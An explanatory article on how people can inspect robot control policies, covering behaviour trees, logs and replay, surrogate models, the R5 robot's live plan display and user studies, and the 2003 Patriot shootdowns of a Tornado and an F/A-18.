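# Policy transparency in military and civilian robots: how people can inspect what a coded or learned controller is doing

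## What a robot policy is and what it means to inspect one

A robot's policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. The term comes from control theory and machine learning and does not refer to government policy. Robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars, military drones and air-defence missile batteries all have policies. Policy transparency is how well people can find out what that rule is, whether they are supervising the robot, testing it before use or investigating it after an accident.

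A coded policy is a set of rules or a program written by a person or, nowadays, a language model. A learned policy gets its behaviour from training. It is usually a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A training program tunes the weights until the robot scores well on a measure that engineers have picked, but they never write the rule themselves. A learned policy can be easier to read than a coded one, because training can produce a list of tests that fits on a page, and a hand-written program can run to a million lines.

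A policy can be written as a function π, where π(s) = a means that the robot takes action a in state s. The state is the list of inputs the policy receives at one moment, such as position, speed and distance to an obstacle. Some policies are partly random, in which case π(a|s) gives the probability of each action. Others have memory, so their actions also depend on earlier inputs. *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2021) writes the general case as f(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ), a function of every input so far, and reserves the word "reactive" for policies that use only the latest input. A reactive policy with no randomness always gives the same action in the same state, like a lookup table.

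### One patrol robot, written four ways

Take a small robot that patrols a warehouse at night. Its state has three entries: the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, the battery charge, and whether its camera software has detected a person. It has four actions: stop, charge (drive to the charger and stay there), alert (halt and call the operator) and patrol. A designer might write its policy as ranked rules:

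```
1. obstacle closer than 0.5 m  ->  stop
2. battery below 20%           ->  charge
3. person detected             ->  alert
4. otherwise                   ->  patrol
```

The robot's computer scans the list from the top many times a second and carries out the first rule whose condition holds. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, trace this form to the "teleo-reactive programs" that Nils Nilsson introduced at Stanford in 1994. If each condition is either true or false, the entire policy maps eight possible situations to actions: four to stop, two to charge, one to alert and one to patrol.

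A finite state machine expresses the policy as circles and arrows. Each circle stands for an activity, and each arrow is labeled with the condition for switching. Engineers call the circles "states", but "mode" is clearer because "state" also means the list of sensor quantities. The patrol robot has four modes. To behave exactly like the ranked rules, it needs an arrow from every mode to every other, or 4 × 3 = 12 arrows, and a fifth mode would bring the count to 20. The labels also get longer. The arrow from patrol to alert has to read "person detected, and no obstacle within 0.5 m, and battery at least 20%", because with "person detected" alone, two arrows could apply at once. Even so, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* that industry still prefers state machines because they are intuitive and simple to design.

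A behaviour tree puts the priorities into the shape of the diagram:

```
Fallback
 |- Sequence: [obstacle closer than 0.5 m?] [stop]
 |- Sequence: [battery below 20%?]          [charge]
 |- Sequence: [person detected?]            [alert]
 |- [patrol]
```

The root sends a signal called a "tick" at a fixed rate, and every part that receives a tick returns Success, Failure or Running. Sequences and Fallbacks both tick their children in order, but a Sequence stops at the first child that does not succeed, and a Fallback stops at the first that does not fail. Suppose the nearest obstacle is 3 m away, the battery is at 15% and the camera software has detected a person. The obstacle condition returns Failure, so the Fallback moves on. The battery condition returns Success, and the charge action starts and returns Running, so the tick never reaches the person branch.

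Return values also let the tree cover a case that the ranked rules ignore. If the robot's radio is dead, the alert action returns Failure and the Fallback moves on to patrol, so a robot that has found an intruder but cannot report it will resume its round. That may not be what the robot should do, but a reader can see from the diagram that it will happen. Behaviour trees began in computer games and are now common in robotics. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) cites their use in the navigation software of ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robots.

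A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the state, ending in an action. For example, a tree might first test whether an obstacle is closer than 0.5 m. If so, the robot stops. If not, the tree tests whether the battery is below 20%, and if it is, the robot charges. Otherwise, the robot sends an alert if there is a person and patrols if there isn't. Each decision takes at most three tests. Unlike a behaviour tree, a decision tree isn't told whether its actions succeeded, so it would need a separate test to detect the dead radio.

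For the robot described so far, the choice among the four is a matter of convenience, but it matters once the robot needs memory. Under the ranked rules, the robot docks at 19%, charges to 20%, leaves because rule 2 no longer applies, and returns a minute later. The obvious fix is to add a charging mode that the robot leaves only at 90%. Then, if the battery is at 50%, the aisle is clear and nobody is around, the robot should charge if it was already charging and patrol if it was not. The three inputs don't show whether it was already charging, so the controller has to store that information.

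Biggar and colleagues proved that this divide is general. When they have no memory, ranked rules, decision trees and behaviour trees can express exactly the same policies, and state machines can express strictly more. Adding a stored variable that they can read and write lets the other three match state machines, but makes them harder to inspect. For example, under the rule "if have opened door, walk through", someone who has the complete diagram and sees the robot in front of an open door still cannot predict what it will do without knowing whether the robot opened it. A charging flag in the patrol robot's behaviour tree has the same effect.

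### The same policy as weights

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints a very small learned policy in full. The policy drives a simulated car in a standard test problem, using position and speed as inputs. It calculates a score for each of three actions, the first being 0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575, and takes the action with the highest score. This policy is linear and has nine numbers. A neural network adds layers between the inputs and the scores. A modest network for the patrol robot might have sixteen intermediate units, each of which multiplies the three inputs by three weights, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. The scores for stop, charge, alert and patrol are then four weighted sums of those sixteen results, each with its own added constant, for a total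 of 132 numbers.

The robot goes to charge when the score for charge overtakes the score for patrol, so none of the 132 numbers is the 20% battery threshold. The switch may happen at 23% when the aisle is cluttered and at 17% when it is empty. A person can print the policy and check every digit, yet learn almost nothing about when the robot will go and charge.

Coded policies have an opaque part too. In rule 3, "person detected" is the output of camera software, very likely a learned network. Someone reading the rules can see what the robot does once the detector fires but not when it fires, which is perhaps more important for a robot that works near people.

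### Why watching the robot is not enough

An operator who watched the patrol robot for a month would see it stop for pallets, return to its charger and call in the occasional late worker. This behaviour fits the ranked rules, but it also fits many other policies that agree with them in every situation that came up that month and differ elsewhere. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) note that repeatedly observing a robot that learns from people shows parts of what it has learned, but a gap remains between what it has learned and what people believe it has learned.

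The patrol robot has this kind of fault. If an intruder appears while the battery is below 20%, rule 2 takes priority, and the robot drives to its charger without calling anyone. The two conditions may not occur together for a year, but someone can find the fault just by reading the four rules, if they think to check that combination.

Watching a robot also doesn't always show why it acted. When the robot stops in front of a person, either rule 1 or rule 3 may be the cause, and an observer can't tell which until a call reaches the operator or fails to. If the policy uses memory, the robot can act differently in two identical scenes, and an observer may mistake a charging mode for a malfunction.

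### Two things called a graphical model

Much of the work on inspection involves diagrams, and the same terms are used both for diagrams that are themselves the policy and for diagrams that are not. *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020) describes behaviour trees as graphical models, meaning diagrams of control flow. A behaviour tree is the policy itself, because the robot's computer executes it and editing it changes the robot's behaviour.

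The other kind is a graph that an analyst estimates from data. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes how to build one. People choose a few yes-or-no descriptions, such as "battery low" or "person near", which sort every recorded state into a manageable number of situations. They then count how often the robot took each action in each situation, to estimate P(a|s), and how often that action led to each next situation, to estimate P(s′|a, s). For the patrol robot, the graph might show that it always patrolled in "aisle clear, battery fine, nobody near", and that 3% of those moments led to "person near". The method requires no knowledge of the robot's internals, so it works on a controller with 132 weights as well as on one with four rules. But the graph only summarises recorded behaviour, so it leaves out an intruder appearing when the battery is low unless that happened during recording,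 and editing the graph does not change the robot.

This estimated kind is usually called a "policy graph", though some papers, such as *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013), use the term for the controller itself.

### Logs and replay

A log is the robot's time-stamped record of its own running, and what it records limits what anyone can find out later. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that grades robots by what they record for accident investigators. A lower grade requires sensor inputs, user commands and the outputs to the motors. Higher grades add the robot's high-level decisions and then the reasons for them. The extra detail matters even for the patrol robot. The entry "obstacle 6 m, battery 50%, no person, action charge" looks like a breach of the rules unless the log also records "mode: charging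 since 02:10", which shows that the behaviour was correct.

Replay means feeding recorded inputs back through a policy, or playing back its recorded decisions, to see what it did and why. Suppose the patrol robot hits a trolley. Its log shows that the last four distances to the trolley, recorded every half second, were 1.9, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4 m. Rule 1 fired at 0.4 m, but the robot needs 0.6 m to brake. A tester raises the rule's threshold to 1.0 m and runs the same four readings through the new policy, which outputs "stop" at 0.9 m, half a second earlier.

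This is open-loop replay, in which the recorded readings stay the same whatever the new policy does. After the new policy commands a stop, the next reading is still 0.4 m, because the real robot kept rolling that night. The tester therefore learns when the two versions choose different actions, but not whether the new one would have avoided the trolley. For that the tester needs closed-loop replay, in which a simulator calculates new readings from the new policy's actions. Here the simulated robot would stop 0.3 m short of the trolley, if the simulator models the brakes correctly.

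Some tests fall in between. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a test system for self-driving software, the simulator generates what the car under test senses, while all other road users follow their recorded tracks whatever that car does. This keeps their movements realistic and repeatable, but it can also produce accidents that a real person would avoid. If a worker was walking close behind the patrol robot in the recording, and the new policy made the robot stop, the simulated worker would walk into it. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by having each simulated vehicle follow its recorded path until something blocks it, then brake. The result then depends on a model of how others behave, as well as on the recording.

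### Surrogates and fidelity

When a policy is unreadable, an analyst can build a readable surrogate, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) defines as a simpler model that learns to mimic a complex one. For the patrol robot, the analyst could run many states through the network, record the action it outputs for each, and fit a decision tree to these state-action pairs. Researchers have extracted trees from much larger controllers in this way.

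Fidelity measures how good the imitation is. *ReShap* (2026) gives the common definition, the share of tested states in which surrogate π′ and original π output the same action:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π′(s) = π(s)]

where S is the set of tested states and the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. A high score can mislead. Say the analyst tests 1,000 moments from a quiet night, on which the network output patrol 940 times, charge 40 times, alert 15 times and stop 5 times. A surrogate that copies everything except the stops has a fidelity of 99.5%, and anyone who relied on it would believe that the robot never brakes. The number also covers only the states in the sample. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* keeps agreement on a finite set of points apart from equivalence on every possible input, which is a far stronger property and often much harder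 to establish. Checking the eight situations would not establish it for the patrol robot's network, since its thresholds can move with the exact distance and charge.

### Following one decision and grasping the whole

A readable form is useful only if people can work through it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls this property simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model and step through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton was writing about models that make predictions, and Kohler and colleagues apply the idea to policies.

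Lipton also saw that the term covers both the ability to follow a single decision and the ability to take in the entire model. The patrol robot's tree is easy on both counts. A full tree with twenty levels of questions still takes only twenty answers per decision, but it has over a million endings, too many for anyone to keep in mind. The 132-weight network is roughly the reverse. It fits on one sheet of paper, but a single decision takes 112 multiplications, and working through them is little help with the next state. Lipton concludes that no form of model is inherently readable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact network.

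To understand a policy, a person also has to know what its inputs mean. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) extract decision trees from programs that play video games. The first test in one tree is whether "Feature_12" is at most 14173.283. Feature 12 is one of sixteen numbers that a network produces by compressing the screen. Few people could say what it has to do with the game, even though the tree is easy to follow to an action.

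### Who inspects, and when

Winfield and colleagues distinguish five audiences for transparency: end users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. They separate them because information that is clear to one audience may be useless to another. For robot policies, these audiences differ most in how much time they have to inspect the policy.

When the patrol robot halts in aisle 9, the operator has seconds to decide whether to send someone. The message "Stop: obstacle at 0.4 m" is enough for that, and the full policy would only get in the way. The operator needs to follow one decision as it happens, and some robots support this with a live display of the plan that marks the active branch.

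Testers have weeks to inspect a policy, and they need to understand all of it, including how it handles situations that have never occurred. They can check combinations of conditions, such as an intruder appearing when the robot's battery is low. They can also run old logs through a new version of the policy, or build a surrogate model and look for states where it disagrees with the original.

The investigator works after the event and may have months, but has only the evidence that the designers chose to record. The investigator must reconstruct one decision and find its cause, which could be a bad rule, a wrong input such as a missed detection, or a stored mode that no longer fitted the situation. If the log doesn't include the mode, even rerunning the exact program may not reproduce what the robot did.

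An investigator will also want to know why charging outranks calling for help, but inspecting the policy doesn't show this. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, observe that policy transparency reveals which action a system has learned to take in each state, and that the only further reason available for a learned agent's action is that it is expected to maximise the agent's reward. To learn the reasons behind the patrol robot's coded rules, the investigator has to ask the designer.

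## A search robot that displays its plan as it runs

R5 is a small tracked robot that Robert Wortham designed at the University of Bath to study how well people understand a machine by watching it. It searches an area for humans, a task a robot might do after a building collapse or in a commercial cold store. It runs on an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist circuit board, and has infrared sensors at its corners and a moving head with an ultrasonic rangefinder and a heat sensor. Its coded policy is a reactive plan, a ranked set of goals with triggers, similar to the patrol robot's ranked rules. While R5 runs, a nearby screen can highlight its current goal. In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested whether this screen helps people who have never seen the robot understand it.

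### Six drives and their triggers

Wortham and colleagues call the goals "drives" and list them from highest priority to lowest:

| Drive | Trigger | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sleep | R5 is close to an obstacle and is not busy confirming a human; the drive's priority climbs with time | Shuts down for a fixed interval to save battery |
| 2. Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for example because R5 is jammed | Stops, signals for help and waits |
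| 3. Moving So Look | R5 is moving and its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
| 4. Detect Human | R5 has travelled a set distance since it last confirmed a human, something is close ahead, and the heat sensor responds | Moves and flashes coloured lights to get the person to move around |
| 5. Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors pick up a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns towards the less blocked side |
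| 6. Roam | R5 is not asleep | Drives around, steering away from obstacles |

A high-priority drive does not block the ones below it as long as its trigger is narrow. For example, Moving So Look outranks Roam, but Roam can continue once the head is scanning because the trigger for Moving So Look no longer holds.

Two of the drives depend on memory. Sleep starts with a very low priority that rises steadily until the robot sleeps, so it takes a while to reach the top of the list. As with the patrol robot's charging mode, an observer can't tell from the scene alone whether R5 is about to shut down. Detect Human depends on how far R5 has travelled since it last confirmed a human. If two people lay trapped side by side, R5 might confirm the first and then ignore the second. An observer couldn't work out why from R5's movements, but someone reading the plan could find the reason in the drive's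 trigger.

### From the planner to the screen

The program that runs the plan, Instinct, works in cycles. Theodorou (2017) explains in *ABOD3* that only one drive can be active in each cycle. Each drive has a subplan. Some subplans are fixed sequences, such as stopping, signalling and waiting when the motors overload. Others contain several options that work like drives at a lower level of the tree, each with its own priority and trigger.

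Instinct reports on every element of this tree through six callbacks, which are small functions it runs when an event occurs. Five report that an element is executing, has succeeded, has failed, has hit an error or is still in progress. The sixth reports on the plan's sensor checks. R5 sends these reports as text over Wi-Fi to a server, which writes them to disk. Each entry includes the time in milliseconds since the run started.

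The program ABOD3 turns the reports into a picture. It draws the plan as a tree and makes each element flash when Instinct calls it. Elements that Instinct has called often recently glow more brightly, and those it has stopped calling dim over a period that the user can set. The glow helps designers as well as spectators, because two parts of a plan that keep triggering and cancelling each other both stay lit.

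ABOD3 can receive the reports live from the robot or read them from a saved log. With a log, it can also play a video of the run and use the timestamps to synchronize the tree with the video. The replay shows R5's recorded decisions without running the policy again.

### Detect Human interrupts Roam

Suppose R5 is roaming across its pen and a researcher steps in front of it. R5 slept recently, so Sleep has a low priority. The motors are drawing a normal current, and the head is already scanning. R5 has gone far enough since its last confirmed human, the rangefinder finds something close ahead, and the heat sensor responds. Detect Human now has everything it needs, and it outranks Roam. Instinct breaks off Roam's subplan before it is complete and starts the other one. In simplified form, with invented times, the log might read:

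```
41.20 s   Roam            in progress
41.25 s   heat sensor     responds
41.25 s   Detect Human    executing
41.30 s   Detect Human    in progress
47.90 s   Detect Human    succeeded
47.95 s   Roam            executing
```

On the screen, the Roam box fades while the Detect Human box flashes and brightens. A spectator who can't see the screen sees the robot stop exploring, shuffle about and flash coloured lights at someone's feet.

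If the researcher stands close enough to set off the corner sensors, the triggers for both Detect Human and Emergency Avoid hold. Detect Human ranks higher, so R5 should keep flashing its lights before it backs away. A designer might want the opposite order for a heavier robot.

### Two experiments with the display

Wortham and colleagues first ran an online study with 45 people, split into two groups with similar numbers of programmers and a similar mix of men and women. Both groups watched a five-minute video of R5 moving among objects and interacting with a researcher. One group's video also showed the ABOD3 display. Participants then answered questions in their own words about what the robot was doing and why. A researcher scored each answer 0 for wrong or missing, 1 for partly right or 2 for right. One of the four questions turned out to be ambiguous, so only three counted and the maximum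 score was 6.

The second study ran for three days at a science museum in Bristol, where visitors sat beside the pen and watched the real robot for at least three minutes. A large monitor at the front of the pen either showed the live display or was off, depending on the time of day. The analysis covers 55 adults.

| | Online, no display | Online, display | Museum, no display | Museum, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
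| People | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy score (stated scale 0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display raised accuracy by about a point and a half in both studies (p = 0.0065 online and p = 0.0013 in the museum). The museum groups were less well matched, because a visitor's group depended on when they came, and those who saw the display were eight years younger on average. But age probably explains little of the improvement in accuracy, since it was almost the same online, where the groups were closer in age.

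In the online study, 15 of 23 people who saw the display said the robot was thinking, compared with 8 of 22 who didn't see it (p = 0.050). This surprised the researchers, who had expected people who could see the mechanism to describe the robot in less human terms. They suggest that people assume it is easy to get around a room and were surprised by the number of steps on the screen. In the museum study, the difference was small and could easily have been chance (p = 0.50). Ratings of the robot's intelligence barely differed between the groups in either study.

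### What the accuracy score measures

The three questions that counted online were what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. All three answers involve detecting a human. The label "Detect Human" was legible on the screen and lit up when the robot began its routine with the lights, so a viewer could gain several points by reading those two words. The label is useful to a bystander, but reading it does not require understanding how the six drives are ranked or what triggers them.

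The ambiguous question, why the robot stopped every so often, is a better test of that. The researchers had in mind the Sleep drive, which lit up whenever R5 stood still with its lights off, but some people thought the question was about the short pauses for scanning. Only one of the 23 display viewers identified Sleep, although it was on the screen each time. In the museum, the researchers reworded the question to mention the lights going out, and six visitors answered correctly.

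Some people who saw the display also badly misunderstood what R5 was doing. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) quotes several who had science or engineering degrees. One thought R5 was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket, and another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture.

The marking was coarse, and a single researcher did all of it. The researcher did not know which group each participant was in, though an answer that repeated a label from the screen could have revealed the group. Without a second marker, there is no way to tell how much the scores depend on one person's judgement. But the gap between the groups is large enough that a somewhat stricter or more lenient marker would probably still have found it.

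The maximum museum score is also unclear. The researchers counted the reworded Sleep question, which should raise the maximum to 8, but they still give the scale as 0 to 6. A score of 3.52 is 59% on the stated scale and 44% out of 8. The comparison between the groups holds either way, but the percentage is unreliable. Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, adds larger online samples and reports that accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of the experiments.

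No question required people to predict anything, which is a more serious gap, at least for anyone who has to supervise a robot. R5 confirms that it has found a human by getting the person to keep moving in front of its heat sensor, so it could miss someone unconscious under rubble or mistake a dog for a person. An operator who sent R5 into a collapsed building would need to foresee both errors, and the studies did not test whether the display would help.

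### What the hidden branches leave out

Wortham and colleagues collapsed the lower levels of R5's plan for clarity, so most of it was not on the screen. The online video showed little more than the six drives. They printed the complete plan as a single diagram in the 2016 paper, but its labels are too small to read. Their experiments show that people benefit from seeing about six labelled boxes, but do not show whether anyone could follow the full tree as it runs.

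Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, point out that a robot of this kind may call plan elements thousands of times a minute, which would make the display flash dozens of times a second. That is a good reason to hide some of the detail, and they recommend letting users choose how much to see. They expect developers to want the lower levels of the plan and non-specialists to want an overview. They also argue that a military robot should display and record more than a robot receptionist, because the risks are higher and the user is a professional.

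But a fault can be hidden in a branch that the display has collapsed. Emergency Avoid turns R5 towards whichever side looks less blocked. If the left sensor got stuck on "clear", R5 would keep turning left into obstacles, and the Emergency Avoid box would light up as usual. A spectator would have to know which branch to open to see the fault, though an investigator could find it later because the callbacks report every element, whether or not it is on the screen.

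This gets harder as plans grow. If each of the six drives had four elements under it, and each of those had four more, the plan would have 6 + 24 + 96 = 126 elements, and the top level would show about 5% of them. A robot with more jobs would also need more drives, and at some point the designer has to group them under broader labels, such as "safety" or "search". The viewer can then learn very little from a lit box about what triggered it.

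### Spoken and augmented-reality versions

A rescue worker may be unable to hold or watch a monitor. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had the robot speak its choice of behaviour aloud instead, and found that this improved understanding about as much as the visual display did. But speech is slow, so a robot can announce only a small fraction of what its planner does. In Wortham's thesis, a talking robot shown on video made people much more confident that they understood it, and Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones.

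*Improving Robot Transparency* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) presents the other variant, a phone app that films R5 and draws the plan beside the robot in the picture. Because the screen is small, the app shows only the top of the plan at first. Tapping an element opens its branch and hides the others at the same level, so someone looking inside Detect Human can't see that another drive has taken over.

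Rotsidis and colleagues tested the app on 45 people and expected it to make their understanding more accurate, but they report only a sample of answers from each group, with no accuracy scores. Only the app users' answers mention detecting humans, which is encouraging. However, both samples include "occasionally taking pictures", although R5 has no camera of its own. About half of each group thought the robot was "thinking", so the borderline result from the first online study now seems to have been due to chance.

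App users rated R5 as livelier and friendlier, and 17 of 20 said they would trust a robot like it in their home, compared with 11 of 20 without the app (p = 0.038). The researchers count this in the app's favour, but without evidence that app users understood the robot better, it is hard to say whether their extra trust was justified.

### Newer displays on other robots

Later work has directly tested how well people can predict what a robot will do. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a phone app that overlays a mobile robot's destination, planned route and a safety zone on the camera picture. In a study, 58 people watched navigation scenes through this display and answered questions such as which areas would stay safe to stand in. Their average score was 86.5%. NYU Tandon gives no score for people without the app, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The route shows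 a bystander where the robot will go next if nothing changes, but not how it would respond to a change, which an operator can see from a ranked plan like the one in ABOD3.

TRR 318's *Do Visualizations Increase Trust in a Robot?* describes a study in which researchers at Bielefeld University showed people augmented-reality explanations of why a robot had replanned its route, collided with something or failed to arrive. A second group saw the same kind of demonstration without the explanations. The researchers found only a "possible connection" between the explanations and people's understanding and trust, and could not rule out that familiarity or prior knowledge accounted for it.

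In industry, the nearest equivalent to ABOD3 is Groot, a program that displays a behaviour tree and can monitor it while the robot runs. Groot comes with the software library BehaviorTree.CPP. Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues surveyed 34 robotics practitioners for *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026), and 79% of respondents used this library. The researchers also spent three months introducing behaviour trees at a car company, where the team chose the library because of Groot. Practitioners reported that the trees made a robot's decisions clearer and easier to discuss with non-technical colleagues. These are the opinions of people who build robots, and the study did not measure whether watching Groot helps someone understand a robot better.

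The same practitioners had trouble with the size of their trees. At the car company, even a short task with a few possible branches produced what one engineer called a "branching explosion". In the survey, 84% of those who answered agreed that it is hard to decide how much detail to put in the tree, and views were mixed on whether trees scale to bigger tasks. One common remedy is to keep the tree small and leave the rest in ordinary code. A single "Move" element, for example, can stand for fetching a waypoint, planning a path and driving there. This makes the tree easier to read, but it hides the steps more completely than collapsing a branch in ABOD3, which the user can reopen. Groot can't light up the steps inside "Move" because they have no elements in the tree.

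## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the US Army's work on operator displays

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people on board. In both cases, the software had labelled a radar track as an enemy missile. The label came from a coded policy that engineers could read line by line, but the soldiers who had to act on it had nothing like the live plan that R5's spectators could watch.

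### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which the crew controls them. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe two roles at the consoles: an officer who identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and an assistant who fires the missile. In simplified form, an engagement has five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software follows it as a "track", a running record of its position, height and speed.
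2. The battery transmits a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The military term for this exchange is identification friend or foe, or IFF.
3. The software compares the flight path and the IFF result with stored criteria and assigns a label, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on radars).
4. A symbol for the label appears on the screen, and the crew applies the rules of engagement.
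5. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. By 2017, Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His early studies found the logic too "brittle" for ordinary air defence, meaning that it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army first fielded Patriot with guidance not to use the automatic mode. The Army began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for people to work through each engagement, and came home with a great deal of confidence in it.

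### A Tornado that matched the criteria

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a Royal Air Force board of inquiry found. A Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its rules of engagement also let it fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, it met a rule that amounted to this:

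```
flight path fits an anti-radiation missile
AND no valid IFF reply
   ->  label the track "anti-radiation missile"
```

The published accounts give no thresholds, but The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the inputs. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending towards an airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

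The Tornado met the IFF condition because the battery received no reply from it, and the rule treated a missing reply the same way whether the target was a missile or an aircraft with a broken transponder. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault and did not reply. The battery could not check Mode 1 because it had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder that had lost all power would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

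The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and instantly killed both men aboard. The Patriot crew had followed their rules. American investigators traced the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including Patriot's own criteria.

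Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The board gives about one minute. FlightGlobal gives less than a minute and adds that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds, while The Cove gives three minutes from the label to the aircraft's destruction. These may be different intervals, starting when the label appeared or when the crew noticed it, and ending at launch or at impact. The difference between ten seconds and a minute matters a lot when judging a display.

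### What the symbol left out

The accounts describe a symbol, but no display showing which criteria the track had met, how narrowly, or how often friendly aircraft also met them. The Army already had some evidence on the last point. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown Patriot mislabelling tracks, that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and that the information never reached operator training. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that testers had specifically identified the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles.

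Patriot crews learned from a culture that, in words Hawley quotes, emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The British board found that the crew were fully trained, but their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and did not cover how to recognise false alarms.

The Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to the base. Engineers and airspace planners with access to both those procedures and the classification criteria could therefore have compared them before the war and looked for an overlap. A crew facing an incoming symbol would hardly have had time to do this, even with the rules in front of them.

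The crew also had no good way to judge how likely a missile symbol was to be correct. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared nine engagements of real ballistic missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1. If the software mislabelled one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false missiles over the whole war alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. An individual battery would see few of either and might never notice the problem. In the actual war, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units were against friendly aircraft.

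### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units kept the automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The software could still go through an engagement, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

On 2 April, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley (2017), there was no such missile, and electromagnetic interference had created a false track. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars stand close together and follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce "ghost tracks" that look like ballistic missiles. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. If the two batteries' radars were interfering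 with each other, the second battery's report added little evidence that the missile was real.

The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the predicted position, its seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

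This was a hidden-mode problem, like the patrol robot's charging mode. "Ready" meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another, and the person giving the order either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and reflected hindsight bias.

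### What investigators could reconstruct

The British board had the Tornado's accident data recorder, the wreckage, statements from British and American witnesses, and information shared by US Army investigators, who were running their own inquiries. It established that neither crew member had tried to eject, that the navigator had checked the IFF switches at the right times, and that the Patriot battery lacked its Mode 1 codes.

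The board had to infer the fault in the IFF transponder. The transponder had passed a ground check before the flight, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had logged no problem. But the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The board ruled out external damage and a switching error, learned that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit, and concluded that a power failure was the most likely explanation.

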